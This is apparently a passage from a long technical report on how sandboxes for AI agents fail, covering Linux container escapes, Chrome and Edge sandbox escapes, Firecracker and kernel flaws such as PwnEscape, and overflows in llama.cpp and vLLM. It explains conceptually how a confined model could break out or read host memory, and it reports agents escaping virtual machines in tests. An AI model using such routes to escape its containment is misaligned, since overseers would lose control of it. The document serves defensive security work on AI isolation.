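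Google listed fixed versions in its bulletin within five days of Copy Fail's disclosure, but took 48 days to do so for Dirty Frag. By then researchers had found more flaws in the same part of the kernel. Stanescu (2026), in *DirtyClone Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability fixes available*, describes one that affects the same components as both Dirty Frag and a third flaw, Fragnesia.

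The evidence that these flaws allow container escapes is a little less direct than for CVE-2022-0185. Stanescu (2026), in *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations*, says the published exploit gave a user root on a machine without containers, and that nobody had yet published a version that escaped a container. Ubuntu's notice on Copy Fail made the same qualification. Google still treats both flaws as ways to escape a container, which seems right because containers share the page cache.

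Several of these advisories describe the flaws as "local privilege escalation." Administrators often consider such flaws less urgent than network attacks because the attacker must already be running code on the machine, but an AI agent in a container always meets that condition.

### What a safe language would have changed

If the vulnerable code had been written in Rust, CVE-2022-0185 would have caused a crash instead of an escape, because Rust's bounds check would have stopped the write even after the subtraction had wrapped. A crash in the kernel can take down the whole machine, which harms everyone else on the host but does not let anything out of the container.

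Copy Fail and Dirty Frag are harder to classify. They let a program change memory it should not have been able to change, as a memory-safety bug can, but CERT/CC, Google and Ubuntu call them logic flaws because of how they arose. The kernel wrongly listed a read-only page as a place for output and then wrote to it, so a bounds check would not have caught the error.

Rust also distinguishes data that code may change from data that it may only read, and a careful design might have used this to make the compiler reject the mistake. But code that passes pages of memory between the file cache, the network and encryption hardware would probably need some unsafe code, and a programmer would still have had to declare correctly which pages were read-only.

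It is less clear whether Rust would have prevented Dirty Pipe. Rust requires every field to be set when a record is created, but the kernel was reusing an old record, whose flag still held a valid value from its last use. The compiler would have caught the omission only if the programmer had replaced the whole record instead of updating its fields one at a time.

Software that is already in a safe language has similar problems. In June 2026 Google reported several serious flaws in containerd, the program that starts containers on its service, which is written in Go. Most came from trusting names, labels or file paths without validating them, and some could give an attacker control of the host. (The attacker needed permission to create containers, so a program confined in one could not normally use them.)

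The evidence that memory and arithmetic bugs are the weak point is more mixed for containers than for hypervisors. Besides the underflow, Google's bulletins for 2021 and early 2022 include an integer overflow, an out-of-bounds write, a use-after-free and a double free (releasing the same block of memory twice), all in the Linux kernel. But the kernel flaws that caused the most alarm in spring 2026 were of a kind that bounds checks do not address. Famous flaws are not a random sample, though, and years of automated testing may have removed many of the bugs that cause crashes, leaving a larger share of those that don't.

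### A separate kernel for each workload

In its 2026 bulletins, Google advises against relying on containers as a security boundary because "container breakout vulnerabilities are very common". It recommends GKE Sandbox, a version of its service that uses gVisor, and reports that neither Copy Fail nor Dirty Frag affected workloads there. According to CERT/CC, someone who uses Copy Fail inside a virtual machine or microVM takes control of the guest's kernel and alters the guest's page cache, but cannot reach the host's.

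This addresses all four flaws well, and better than either filters or safe languages do. It works whether the root cause is arithmetic or logic, even if no one guessed which system call was dangerous. It also works before a patch exists, which mattered a great deal in the spring of 2026.

Running containers inside a virtual machine protects only what is outside that machine. If an operator puts ten agents' containers into one virtual machine to save money, the agents still share a kernel, and one that escapes its container can reach the other nine. The machines in Google's Kubernetes service are virtual machines, but Google still rated Copy Fail a high-severity flaw for its customers.

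The host still has a Linux kernel, and part of it serves the guests. In July 2026 researchers disclosed Januscape, a classic memory-safety bug in KVM, the kernel's part of the hypervisor. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* describes a use-after-free in the code that tracks a guest's memory, which an attacker with privileged access inside the guest could trigger, possibly to run code on the host. Ubuntu says that the bug affects nested virtualisation, in which a guest runs its own guests, and that the published demonstration only crashed the host, although some reports claimed that a full exploit existed. The fix must go into the host's kernel, so customers who rent virtual machines from a cloud company have to wait for the company to install it.

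## Browser sandbox escapes: integer overflows in Chrome's graphics library

Web browsers ran untrusted code long before AI agents existed. Almost every page includes unvetted JavaScript, which the browser runs on a machine that holds the user's files and passwords. Google's Chrome limits what this code can do by splitting itself into several processes and giving the one that handles web pages few privileges. In 2023, attackers had exploits for two integer overflows in Skia, Chrome's graphics library, that could defeat this separation.

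### How Chrome divides its work

Chrome, Opera and Microsoft Edge share much of their code, which comes from the open-source project Chromium. Chromium's *Security for Agents*, a guide for AI agents that audit the code for bugs, describes how the browser divides its work among processes. Each page's content runs in a renderer process, and content from different sites usually gets separate renderers. Renderers have the strongest sandbox. The GPU process, which works with the graphics chip, and the network process have weaker ones. The browser process, which coordinates the others, has no sandbox.

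A renderer that needs something sensitive, such as a file, has to request it by sending a message to a more trusted process. Under Chromium's guidelines, reviewers of these messages must assume that an attacker fully controls the less trusted side and can send messages that the normal code never would. A hypervisor's device code should be written with the same assumption about its guest, but the floppy controller code behind VENOM was not.

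An attack from a web page therefore usually requires two flaws. The first gives the attacker control of the renderer. It is often in V8, which has its own memory sandbox that the attacker must also get past. The second is in a process that handles the renderer's messages, or in the operating system. Chromium's developers count the second step as an escape even if the attacker reaches only a process with a weaker sandbox, so an escape doesn't always mean control of the computer. If an AI model's code runs inside a browser page, it faces the same restrictions as code from any other web page.

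### The two Skia flaws

Clément Lecigne of Google's Threat Analysis Group reported the first flaw, CVE-2023-2136, on 12 April 2023. Six days later, Sista (2023) announced the fix in *Stable Channel Update for Desktop*, which described the flaw as "Integer overflow in Skia", rated it high severity and confirmed that an exploit existed "in the wild". According to the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, in an entry reproduced by GCVE, an attacker must first compromise the renderer and could then "potentially" escape the sandbox. The catalogue also lists ChromeOS, Android and Flutter, Google's toolkit for building apps, as affected.

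Lecigne and a colleague, Benoît Sevens, reported the second flaw, CVE-2023-6345, on 24 November. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2023) followed on 28 November. BornCity's *Google Chrome 118.0.5993.15 and 119.6045.199/.200* reproduces the advisory text, which has the same description and exploit warning as in April. MITRE's *CVE-2023-6345* (2023), the official catalogue record, again describes an attack that requires a compromised renderer.

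Sevens and Lecigne later published an analysis of the second flaw's cause. Skia can draw a surface from a list of points, called vertices. To save work, it merges successive drawing operations and adds up their vertex counts. It stored the total in a signed 32-bit integer without checking that it would fit. Such an integer can be negative and goes no higher than 2,147,483,647.

Suppose that the total were a signed 8-bit number, which runs from −128 to 127, and that Skia merged three operations of 100 vertices each:

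- The first two should add up to 200, but the total wraps round to −56.
- The third operation brings the total to 44.
- Skia reserves memory for 44 vertices, then goes through the three operations and writes 300.

Each operation's count was correct, so checking the operations individually would not have revealed the problem. The fix tests whether the new total would fit and, if it wouldn't, does not merge the operations.

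Skia already contained a check that would have caught the bad write. Before writing, the code compared the amount of data with the space left in the buffer, but this check was an assertion, which the compiler includes in developers' builds and omits from the version users receive. Chromium does keep some checks in its released builds, including one on a common type of buffer, and they crash the process immediately if a program goes out of bounds. C++ programmers can have bounds checks, but they have to choose them each time. Similarly, Skia used overflow-checking functions for arithmetic in some places, but Sevens and Lecigne thought that using them consistently across the whole library would be error-prone.

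Both exploits used the same technique to reach Skia from the renderer. The April fix had evidently repaired one flaw without blocking that technique.

### What the advisories left out

Google fixed these flaws in six and four days, while Broadcom took 60 and 74 days to fix the flaws from Pwn2Own. Google moved faster because attackers already had exploits. Its advisories don't say how long the attackers had had them, or who the attackers and victims were. Google later linked an exploit for the first flaw to the spyware company Intellexa, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Intellexa Exploits Zero-Day Vulnerabilities with Spyware*.

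Sista explained that Google may withhold the technical details until most users have the fix, and for longer if other projects use the same library and have not yet fixed it. This is sensible for Skia because so many products include it. But as with the Linux kernel, the secrecy is only partial, because changes to Skia's source code are public.

Chrome also updates itself, though the April fix was due to reach users over "days/weeks". A browser packaged into a container for AI agents may not update automatically, in which case it stays vulnerable until somebody rebuilds the container.

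### The rule of two

Chromium's developers have a rule for deciding where risky code may run. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which dates from 2019 according to Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, lists three properties and allows a piece of code to have at most two of them:

- It handles untrustworthy input, meaning input that comes from an untrusted source or has a complicated format.
- Its language is unsafe, such as C or C++.
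- It runs with high privilege.

The security team generally rejects new features that have all three. Developers can rewrite the code in a safe language, move it into a sandboxed process, or accept only input that provably comes from a trusted source. They can also have a sandboxed process convert the input to a simpler format first. A renderer, for example, might decode a PNG image and pass on only the pixels.

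By these definitions, Skia broke the rule. It is a C++ library, and its instructions came from a renderer that might be compromised. The faulty code in the second case belonged to the part of Skia that draws with the graphics chip, so it probably ran in the GPU process, which is highly privileged under the rule. Two of Skia's data types are considered safe under the rule, but they hold little more than pixels and their dimensions, which are much easier to check than a long sequence of drawing operations.

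Chromium's developers acknowledge that some existing code violates the rule, such as the network process on Windows. In another document, they call the combination of properties that the rule forbids "the doom zone". They would like to give each site its own network process, which would greatly reduce the harm from a break-in but also greatly increase the number of processes. They also admit that the rule is stopping colleagues from shipping features.

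A service on Samsung phones had all three properties. It provides AI features to other apps and automatically scans the phone's pictures, using a C++ library with no sandbox. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes malicious images that exploited a single memory bug in that library. The bug gave the attackers access to all the images and videos on the phone.

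The rule also applies to a model's output. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* says developers must assume that an attacker who can control any of a model's input controls all of its output. Developers may not use a model to clean up untrusted data. Anything that reads the output has to run in a sandbox, unless the model can return only simple types, such as a list of numbers.

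Suppose an agent works in a microVM, and a service on the host collects the agent's files and makes previews of them for the user. If the service is written in C++ and can read other customers' data, it has all three properties: untrusted input, an unsafe language and high privilege. A malformed image could let the agent run code on the host even if the hypervisor worked perfectly. The company could decode the images in Rust or put the preview service in its own sandbox. Checking where the files came from would not help, because a valid signature would prove only that the agent had made them.

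### Escapes that needed no memory corruption

In March 2025 Google fixed CVE-2025-2783, a flaw that the security company Kaspersky had found attackers using against media outlets, educational institutions and government organisations in Russia. Google wrote in MITRE's *CVE-2025-2783* (2025) that Chrome's messaging system on Windows provided an incorrect handle "in unspecified circumstances".

A handle is a number that a Windows program uses to refer to something the system manages, such as an open file or another process. The meaning of a few special values depends on what is using them. The value −2, for instance, means "the thread that is using this number" (a thread is a sequence of instructions running within a process), so it refers to a different thread when it passes to another process. Charrier and colleagues explain that Chrome did not properly validate these values. A compromised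 renderer could use the mistake to obtain handles it should not have had, then use those handles to run code in more powerful processes.

The exploit used a logic flaw, not a buffer overflow or an integer overflow. Kaspersky, quoted by SecurityWeek, said it had bypassed the sandbox "without doing anything obviously malicious or forbidden". Infosecurity Magazine's *Chrome Zero-Day Actively Exploited in Attacks by Mem3nt0 mori* reported that Firefox's developers then found a related flaw in their own browser. Gough, one of Chrome's defenders, covers the Chrome flaw and a second logic flaw that allowed an escape on Windows, CVE-2025-4609, in the talk *Responding to an ITW Chrome Sandbox Escape (Twice!)*.

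The 2025 attack may still have begun with a memory bug. Kaspersky never obtained the other exploit, which apparently first ran the attackers' code, so the flaw it used is unknown.

Orange Tsai's escape from Edge at Pwn2Own in May 2026 is a clearer case, because all four flaws were logic flaws. Childs put the prize at $175,000, more than the contest had paid for an escape from ESXi the year before. The Zero Day Initiative has described three of the flaws in separate advisories. *(Pwn2Own) Microsoft Edge Origin Validation Error Security Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) concerns a sign-in feature that did not properly check which site some web content came from. According to the other two advisories, a flaw in how Edge moved between pages let one site run a script as if the script belonged to another site, and Edge used a file path without validating it when handling feedback logs.

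None of these flaws would look very alarming in a list of bugs, and the sign-in flaw scored only 4.3 out of 10. In the summary of a later talk, Tsai writes that some bugs look "unexploitable, even like features" until someone chains them, and says the talk will explain how AI helped. If models are good at finding such combinations, scoring flaws one at a time will understate the danger.

Microsoft dates the version that fixed the sign-in flaw to 15 May, the day after Tsai's demonstration. It did not announce that flaw or the navigation flaw until 4 June, according to Impress Watch's *「Microsoft Edge」に146件もの脆弱性、うち21件は深刻度最高の「Critical」*, so anyone who updated promptly had the sign-in fix before Microsoft announced the flaw.

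### A browser in a safe language

Rust's bounds check would very probably have reduced the second Skia flaw to a crash, as with the kernel underflow of 2022. A crash is a much smaller problem in a browser than in a kernel, and Chromium's developers don't class such crashes as security bugs. The first flaw would probably also have been reduced to a crash, though fewer of its details are public.

The escapes that Charrier and colleagues collected from 2025 are less encouraging. There were five, and the handle flaw was the only one without a memory bug, but the other four depended on memory bugs in software beneath the browser. The last column of this table is a judgement about each case:

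| Escape | Where the fault was | Cause | Would a browser in Rust have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-2136 | Skia | Integer overflow | Probably |
| CVE-2023-6345 | Skia | Integer overflow, then out-of-bounds write | Very probably |
| CVE-2025-2783 | Chrome's messaging on Windows | Special handle not validated | No |
| CVE-2025-48543 | Android's runtime for apps | Use-after-free | No |
| CVE-2025-27038 | Qualcomm's graphics library | Use-after-free | No |
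| CVE-2025-6558 | Library for Mali graphics chips | Out-of-bounds write | No |
| CVE-2025-14174 | Chrome's graphics layer and Apple's driver | Wrong buffer size, then out-of-bounds access | Probably not |
| Edge, 2026 | Several features of Edge | Four logic flaws | No |

Chrome has to load chip makers' graphics libraries into its own GPU process, where they share its memory. An attacker can use a bug in one of these libraries to take over the process, whatever language Chrome is written in. In the Apple case, Chrome's graphics layer passed the driver the wrong buffer size. Rust would have checked Chrome's own accesses to the buffer, but it could not have checked what the driver did with the wrong size. Google fixed the Mali case by having Chrome reject the sequence of commands that triggered the bug, and a programmer using Rust would still have had to think of that check.

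A rewrite could still be useful. Eight cases are a small sample, and attackers may have turned to drivers and logic flaws because browser makers had already removed the easier memory bugs. Charrier and colleagues found that browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days exploited in 2025. They took this as a sign that hardening works, but also thought attackers had become better at hiding. Browsers also still have memory bugs. An Edge update of 28 May 2026 fixed 146 flaws inherited from Chromium, 21 of them critical, and Impress Watch's list includes at least six critical memory bugs in graphics code. In June, GCVE recorded another escape from Chrome on Android, through a buffer overflow in the GPU code.

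A safe language would remove many of those bugs, but programmers would still have to decide correctly which requests the trusted process should accept. Chromium's rule includes a warning about this. A program can read a file path without any memory error even if the path points outside the folder where it belongs.

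## Firecracker: a flaw in a memory-safe monitor and a flaw in the kernel beneath it

Chrome is still mostly written in C++, so any estimate of how much a memory-safe language would help it is partly guesswork. Firecracker, the microVM monitor behind many agent sandboxes, has been written in Rust from the start, but in 2026 researchers found an out-of-bounds write in its own code. Later that year they found a flaw in the Linux kernel that let a guest read its host's memory even though Firecracker was working as designed.

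### A small monitor on a large kernel

Firecracker, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives a guest few devices beyond a disk, a network card, a serial console and a channel for talking to the host, and it has no floppy controller.

Each microVM has its own Firecracker process on the host. In production, operators are supposed to start that process through a companion program called the jailer, which gives it an unprivileged user account, its own namespaces and access to only one folder. A system-call filter blocks most requests to the kernel. An attacker who took over the process would still be in a sandbox, much like the one around the VMX process on ESXi.

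The host kernel supplies KVM and also performs much of the work of Firecracker's devices. When the guest sends a packet, Firecracker reads it from the guest's memory and passes it to a tap device, a software network card inside the host kernel. The kernel's ordinary networking code then handles the packet.

| Part | Language | What a serious bug there can give an attacker | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
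| Guest's kernel | Mostly C | Control of the guest | Copy Fail |
| Firecracker | Rust, some of it unsafe | Control of a confined process on the host | CVE-2026-5747 |
| KVM | C | Control of the host | Januscape |
| Host's networking code | C | Control of the host | PwnEscape |

As with QEMU, the monitor's confinement also depends on the host kernel. The part of the boundary that Amazon wrote for Firecracker is in Rust, but the rest is the kernel's C code, which every other Linux program also uses.

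### Why a monitor needs unsafe code

Even the Rust code is not completely memory-safe. In the Anthropic report *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say that unsafe operations are unavoidable in a virtual machine monitor, because code that deals with hardware must at some point work with raw memory addresses.

For example, Firecracker obtains the guest's memory from the host kernel as a large block and gives it to the guest. The guest's programs can then change that memory at any moment without running any of Firecracker's code. Rust's guarantees depend on the compiler checking all the code that can change a piece of data, and it cannot check the guest's programs.

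Suppose that a guest has 268,435,456 bytes of memory (256 megabytes), and that its network driver announces a packet of 1,500 bytes starting at position 268,435,000:

- Firecracker knows where the guest's memory begins on the host. It adds the packet's position to that address to find the packet.
- The packet would end at position 268,436,500, which is 1,044 bytes past the end of the guest's memory.
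- To the compiler, the address is only a number. It has no way of knowing that the last 1,044 bytes belong to something else.
- A programmer therefore has to write the check that the packet fits. If the check is missing or wrong, Firecracker reads host memory that the guest should never see. With an incoming packet, it would write there.

Programmers usually put this arithmetic and its checks into a small library, so that the rest of the monitor can be ordinary safe Rust. Requests to KVM also need some unsafe code, because they pass addresses to the kernel and the compiler can't verify the layout of the data at those addresses. Reviewers still have far less code to check for memory errors than in QEMU, where all the device code is C. But the unsafe code often handles numbers from the guest, so a mistake there does the most harm.

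Carlini and colleagues note that other memory-safe languages have similar exceptions. Java and Python both give programmers ways to handle raw memory.

### The out-of-bounds write in Firecracker

On 7 April 2026, AWS disclosed an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker that Anthropic had reported (*CVE-2026-5747*, 2026). It affected versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and 1.15.0 on both Intel-compatible and Arm processors. Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fixed it.

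Firecracker's devices follow the virtio standard, in which the guest's driver and the device exchange requests through queues in the guest's memory. The driver writes each queue's length and location into the device's configuration registers, then activates the device. The code that carries these settings is called the transport. According to AWS, a user with root access in the guest could trigger the flaw by changing the queue registers after activation.

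The bulletin doesn't explain why this led to an out-of-bounds write. Most likely, Firecracker checked the settings when the device started and kept relying on that check after the guest changed them. In Rust, such a write also has to involve unsafe code somewhere.

The public records differ slightly on the type of flaw. MITRE's *Out-of-bounds Write in Firecracker virtio-pci Transport* (2026) lists both an out-of-bounds write and a division by zero. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the type as division by zero, although its description also includes the write. The difference matters because Rust always stops a program that divides by zero. That error alone would crash Firecracker, and since each microVM has its own Firecracker process, the guest would mainly harm itself, whereas the write could have let it do more.

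An attacker could run code on the host only under further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or particular snapshot configurations. (A snapshot is a saved copy of a running machine, from which an operator can quickly start new ones.) NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, repeats these conditions without explaining them. They may protect agent sandboxes less than they appear to, because services that start many sandboxes often use snapshots to save time, and Vercel (2026), a web-hosting company that sells Firecracker sandboxes for agents, assumes that hostile code has full access to the guest's kernel.

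The default settings gave better protection. Firecracker normally uses an older transport called MMIO, which did not have the flaw. The vulnerable code was in a newer transport that operators had to turn on when starting Firecracker. It is based on PCI, the standard way of connecting devices in a PC. AWS suggested going back to MMIO as a workaround, though this might reduce speed, and said that the flaw affected none of its own services.

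Administrators could not avoid VENOM by changing QEMU's configuration, because QEMU always set up the floppy controller. Firecracker's operators were vulnerable only if they had enabled an optional feature. That is a good argument for small designs, but there is pressure to add features to them because faster disks and networks are useful. Each optional feature that provides them adds code that a guest can reach.

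### The flaw in an unnamed monitor

Carlini and colleagues published their report, on the same day as AWS's bulletin, about what Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, had found in widely used software. One finding was a flaw in an unsafe operation of a memory-safe monitor used in production. A malicious guest could use it to write outside a buffer in the memory of a host process. They did not name the project because the flaw had no patch. Instead, they published a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that demonstrates the flaw, so they can later prove they had the file.

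This could be CVE-2026-5747, but neither AWS nor Carlini and colleagues say so. Both flaws are out-of-bounds writes that a guest can cause, Anthropic reported both, and they became public within hours of each other. But Carlini and colleagues called theirs unpatched on the day AWS announced its fix. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports, but names the affected project only late in the disclosure process. Until someone confirms that they are the same flaw, it is safer to count them as possibly two.

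Carlini and colleagues say that a guest could easily use the flaw to disrupt the host, and that it might conceivably be part of a longer attack. But Mythos Preview could not write a working exploit for it, which is mildly encouraging because the model was otherwise good at exploits. In a test on known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the browser's usual sandbox, it produced 181 working exploits, while its predecessor had produced two in several hundred attempts.

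The model may have failed because the monitor is a small program with few devices, which leaves fewer useful things to overwrite. Or this particular write may have been hard to exploit, in which case the next flaw could be easier. One failure can't settle the cause. The result is also for a model from April, and by the autumn, agents in OpenAI's tests had escaped from lightweight virtual machines.

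### Vercel's bounty

Vercel runs each sandbox in its own Firecracker microVM, on whole servers that it rents from Amazon. Inside the microVM, the customer's code runs in a container, but Vercel treats the container as a convenience for developers and relies on the microVM for security. A firewall on the host, out of the guest's reach, controls the sandbox's network connections.

From 18 August to 1 September 2026, Vercel offered up to $50,000 per report, and $1 million in total, to researchers who could break out of the microVM or get around the firewall. They had to demonstrate the attack on a running sandbox. Vercel paid nothing for container escapes that reached only the guest's kernel, which would have excluded a bug like Copy Fail.

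Vercel seems to have been at least as worried about the firewall as about the microVM. In announcing the bounty, it argued that an agent does not need to cross a virtual machine's boundary if it can find one network path nobody thought of. Its chief technology officer had also tested the sandbox with an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) that had no safeguards. The model mapped the guest's kernel, built a virtual machine to try out its ideas and wrote a fuzzer, a program that generates test inputs, but it did not escape. Antipov (2026) adds in the Russian news report *Из гостевой VM прямо в root* that Firecracker had withstood a similar test only a month before news of the bounty's main finding came out.

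Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found that flaw and named it PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999). According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), pwn.ai found no misconfiguration in Vercel's sandbox and considered it hardened beyond industry norms. Wallen, in *PwnEscape Poses VM Vulnerability*, puts Yibelo's reward at $50,000, the most Vercel had offered for one report. The lack of attempts on Firecracker at Pwn2Own in May was evidently a poor guide to how safe Firecracker and the kernel beneath it were together.

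Yibelo told The Hacker News that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the main "reasoning engine" in a system that tracked ideas and failed attempts over long sessions. The researchers directed the search, questioned the results and tested the promising ones on their own machines.

### How a checksum overwrote a header

A checksum is a number calculated from a packet's contents so that the receiver can detect damage. If a guest leaves this calculation to the host, it attaches a note about where in the packet the host should calculate and write the checksum. AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026), from a Linux distribution that many companies use on servers, explains that the host kernel used this note without checking it against the packet's IPv4 header. The header is the block at the front of the packet that includes the addresses and the header's own length.

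A false note made the kernel write the checksum over a header that it had already read and acted on. In Yibelo's example, this changed the header's recorded length from 20 bytes to 60, so the kernel treated 40 bytes of other data as part of the header.

The new length was false but within the format's sixty-byte limit for headers, and no number overflowed. If the likely explanation of CVE-2026-5747 is right, PwnEscape resembles that flaw, because in both cases the host relied on something that was correct at first but that the guest could later cause to change.

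AlmaLinux traces the flaw to two features that entered Linux in 2008 and 2010, so parts of it are about ten years older than Firecracker. It also clarifies that the fault is in the kernel's general networking code, not in KVM. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, had announced it as a KVM zero-day on 3 October, as Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reported, and Wallen still called it a KVM flaw on 22 October. Rauch's description may have helped by accident, because for twelve days it directed anyone trying to find the flaw early to the wrong part of the kernel.

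The isolation boundary includes the host's networking code as well as the microVM, because that code receives every packet the guest sends. The Hacker News writes that the flaw "is not in that wall", meaning the microVM. This is true of Firecracker's code, but it could mislead readers into thinking the flaw is outside the isolation boundary.

### Live sandboxes and laboratory machines

Yibelo showed three effects of the flaw, but only one of them on Vercel's live service:

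| Effect | Vercel's live sandboxes | Yibelo's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the host's memory | Shown, and confirmed by Vercel | Shown |
| Crashing the host | Not shown | Shown |
| Running a program as root on the host | Not shown | Shown |

On the live sandboxes, each packet the guest sent could return about 32 bytes of the host's memory. The guest could keep sending packets, and a million of them would return about 32 megabytes. The harm would depend on what was in that memory, which on a shared server could include other customers' data. Vercel said no report in the challenge had shown anyone reading a customer's files, secrets or application data.

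On laboratory machines that Yibelo had set up to match Vercel's, two packets were enough to crash a host and every sandbox on it. Yibelo also used the flaw to take control of a host, but said this was "not a claim of root command execution in any vendor's production environment". In November, OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026) and iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reported a demonstration in which researchers took control of a host from inside a Firecracker guest.

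The live result is the firmest evidence, and it is serious on its own. An isolation boundary should protect secrets as well as contain code, and a model that can read its host's memory might find credentials there that make any further exploit unnecessary. The laboratory results are slightly weaker evidence about Vercel, because its servers could have differed in some way that mattered. But the lack of a live demonstration is not very reassuring, because a responsible researcher would not crash a server that paying customers were using.

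The kernel's maintainers scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and described the attack as local, a condition that an agent already running in a guest meets. AlmaLinux specifically warned operators of code sandboxes. No one had reported a real attack by mid-October.

### Repairing the host

Michael Tsirkin, a developer at Red Hat, wrote the fix. It makes the kernel check, in five places in the networking code, that the checksum note doesn't point into the IPv4 header. The change is deliberately partial. Tsirkin called it "a defence in depth measure" and mentioned a fuller check on packets as they enter the kernel.

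AlmaLinux's repaired kernels were ready for volunteers to test on 16 October, the day after The Hacker News covered the flaw, but had not yet been released for general use. *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* (Guyot, 2026) reports that by 19 October hosting companies had begun restarting their servers and Debian, another distribution, was publishing fixes.

Updating the host kernel is harder than replacing Firecracker. An operator can install a new version of Firecracker and use it for new microVMs while the old ones finish their work. Installing a new host kernel usually requires restarting the server, which interrupts every sandbox on it. As with Januscape, customers have to wait for the host's owner to update it, and most can't check which kernel their host is running.

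### Safe code, few devices and the kernel underneath

Rust made little difference to PwnEscape because the memory error happened in the kernel's C code, after Firecracker had correctly passed on the guest's packet. A monitor could perhaps have checked the guest's note first, but someone would have had to think of adding that check, as with the Mali flaw in Chrome.

Rewriting the kernel's networking code in Rust would have helped more, although nobody is about to rewrite all of it. A rewrite might not have prevented the first error, because the misplaced checksum landed inside the packet, where the kernel was allowed to write, and a bounds check would have let it through. The check would probably have caught the next error, when the kernel went beyond the data it should have been handling, turning the leak into a crash or a lost packet.

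Having few devices keeps Firecracker small enough to review closely, and the default transport kept most operators safe from CVE-2026-5747. But having few devices reduces only the code in the monitor. Firecracker's one simple network card still passes packets to the host kernel's networking code, which has grown for decades and serves every kind of Linux machine. A guest without a network card could not have sent the packets that PwnEscape needed, so an operator whose agents can work offline would do well to remove the card.

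The jailer has a similar limit, because it relies on the kernel to enforce its sandbox. An attacker who used CVE-2026-5747 to run code on the host would still have been inside that sandbox and needed another flaw to get out. PwnEscape corrupted the kernel's memory, so there was no second barrier.

PwnEscape is stronger evidence than the Pwn2Own results that low-level bugs are the weak point of AI isolation. Vercel's bounty paid for gaps in the firewall as well as for escapes from the microVM, so it was not as biased towards memory bugs. The sandbox was also a real, well-maintained product, and a model similar to those that such sandboxes have to contain helped to break it. Still, this is only one flaw, and skilled people had to direct the model. But an AI laboratory that has moved its agents from containers to Firecracker should not assume that they can no longer reach the Linux kernel. It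 can also run its riskiest models on a server with nothing else of value on it, which a cloud company can rarely afford to do.

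## Memory bugs in the software that runs AI models

The bugs in hypervisors, kernels and browsers exist independently of AI. AI systems add their own software, much of it also written in C and C++. A program has to read the model from a file into memory. An inference server then takes users' requests, runs the model and returns its output. The calculations usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which need a driver in the operating system, and a container needs another tool before programs inside it can use a GPU.

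A flaw in this software threatens isolation only if the confined model can reach it. The model cannot reach the file reader, which finishes its work before the model runs. The model's output passes through code that turns it into text, but no model could have triggered any of the flaws below by writing text alone. Programs that an agent runs in its sandbox can do more, because they may be able to use a GPU or send requests to a server.

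### Reading a model file

llama.cpp is an open-source C and C++ library for running models on one's own hardware. Ollama, LM Studio and hundreds of smaller programs rely on it, as Tokarev and Itach (2026) point out in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, so a bug in the library is usually a bug in all of them. Its model files use a format called GGUF. Each file opens with a description of its contents, including the number and shape of its tensors, the tables of numbers that make up a model. llama.cpp uses this description to work out how much memory to reserve.

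That calculation can wrap even with 64-bit numbers, because a file can claim to hold a tensor of any size without containing the data. In llama.cpp's *Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in GGUF Tensor Parsing* (2026), the maintainers describe a case in which the library arrived at 4 megabytes for a tensor that needed exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Suppose that a tensor's stated shape calls for 18,446,744,073,713,745,920 bytes:

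- An unsigned 64-bit number goes no higher than 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, so the total wraps round to 4,194,304.
- The program reserves about 4 megabytes, which is an unremarkable amount for a model.
- Later code goes by the tensor's stated shape and runs past the end of that memory.

A second flaw, CVE-2026-27940, also made the library reserve too little memory. llama.cpp then copied data from the file into that memory and wrote at least 528 bytes too many, according to MITRE's *llama.cpp has a Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in `mem_size` Calculation* (2026). The maintainers fixed the flaw in build b8146 and announced it on 12 March 2026. They had already repaired a similar overflow in the same function, which OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) dates to July 2025, but that repair was incomplete. They had apparently corrected only the reported calculations and left similar ones nearby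 unchanged.

Volunteers maintain the project, and it puts much of the responsibility on users. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* tells them always to run untrusted models in a container, virtual machine or other sandbox, and does not count the dangers of untrusted models as vulnerabilities. A change in January 2026, ngxson's *security* (2026), had narrowed its definition of a vulnerability. The maintainers still published advisories for both file-reader flaws two months later, so in practice they treat such bugs as theirs to fix. The advice to use a sandbox is sensible, but it makes the library's safety depend on the kernels and hypervisors whose flaws are the reason for concern.

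Whoever supplies the model file is best placed to exploit these flaws. An agent could also write a malicious file, but it would gain little by opening the file inside its own sandbox. An agent that does AI research could gain more, because it may train or convert a model and hand the result to a testing service outside the sandbox, which loads the file automatically. An overflow in that service's file reader would be a flaw in the isolation boundary, as would one in a service that makes previews of an agent's images.

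### Inference servers

vLLM, a widely used inference server, is mostly in Python, a memory-safe language. In November 2025 its maintainers nevertheless announced an out-of-bounds write, CVE-2025-62164. Users normally send vLLM text, but it can also accept prompt embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model would otherwise convert the text. A user can send these numbers in a compact form called a sparse tensor, which leaves out the zeros and gives a position for each remaining value. The server unpacks it by reserving a full-sized table and writing every value at its stated position, so a false position can put the write outside the table.

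PyTorch, the library that does the unpacking, can check the positions first. It leaves this check off by default to save time, and vLLM had not turned it on. Python's memory-safety guarantees did not help because the write happened in PyTorch's C++ code. Skia's developers had made a similar choice when they left a bounds check out of the version that Chrome's users received.

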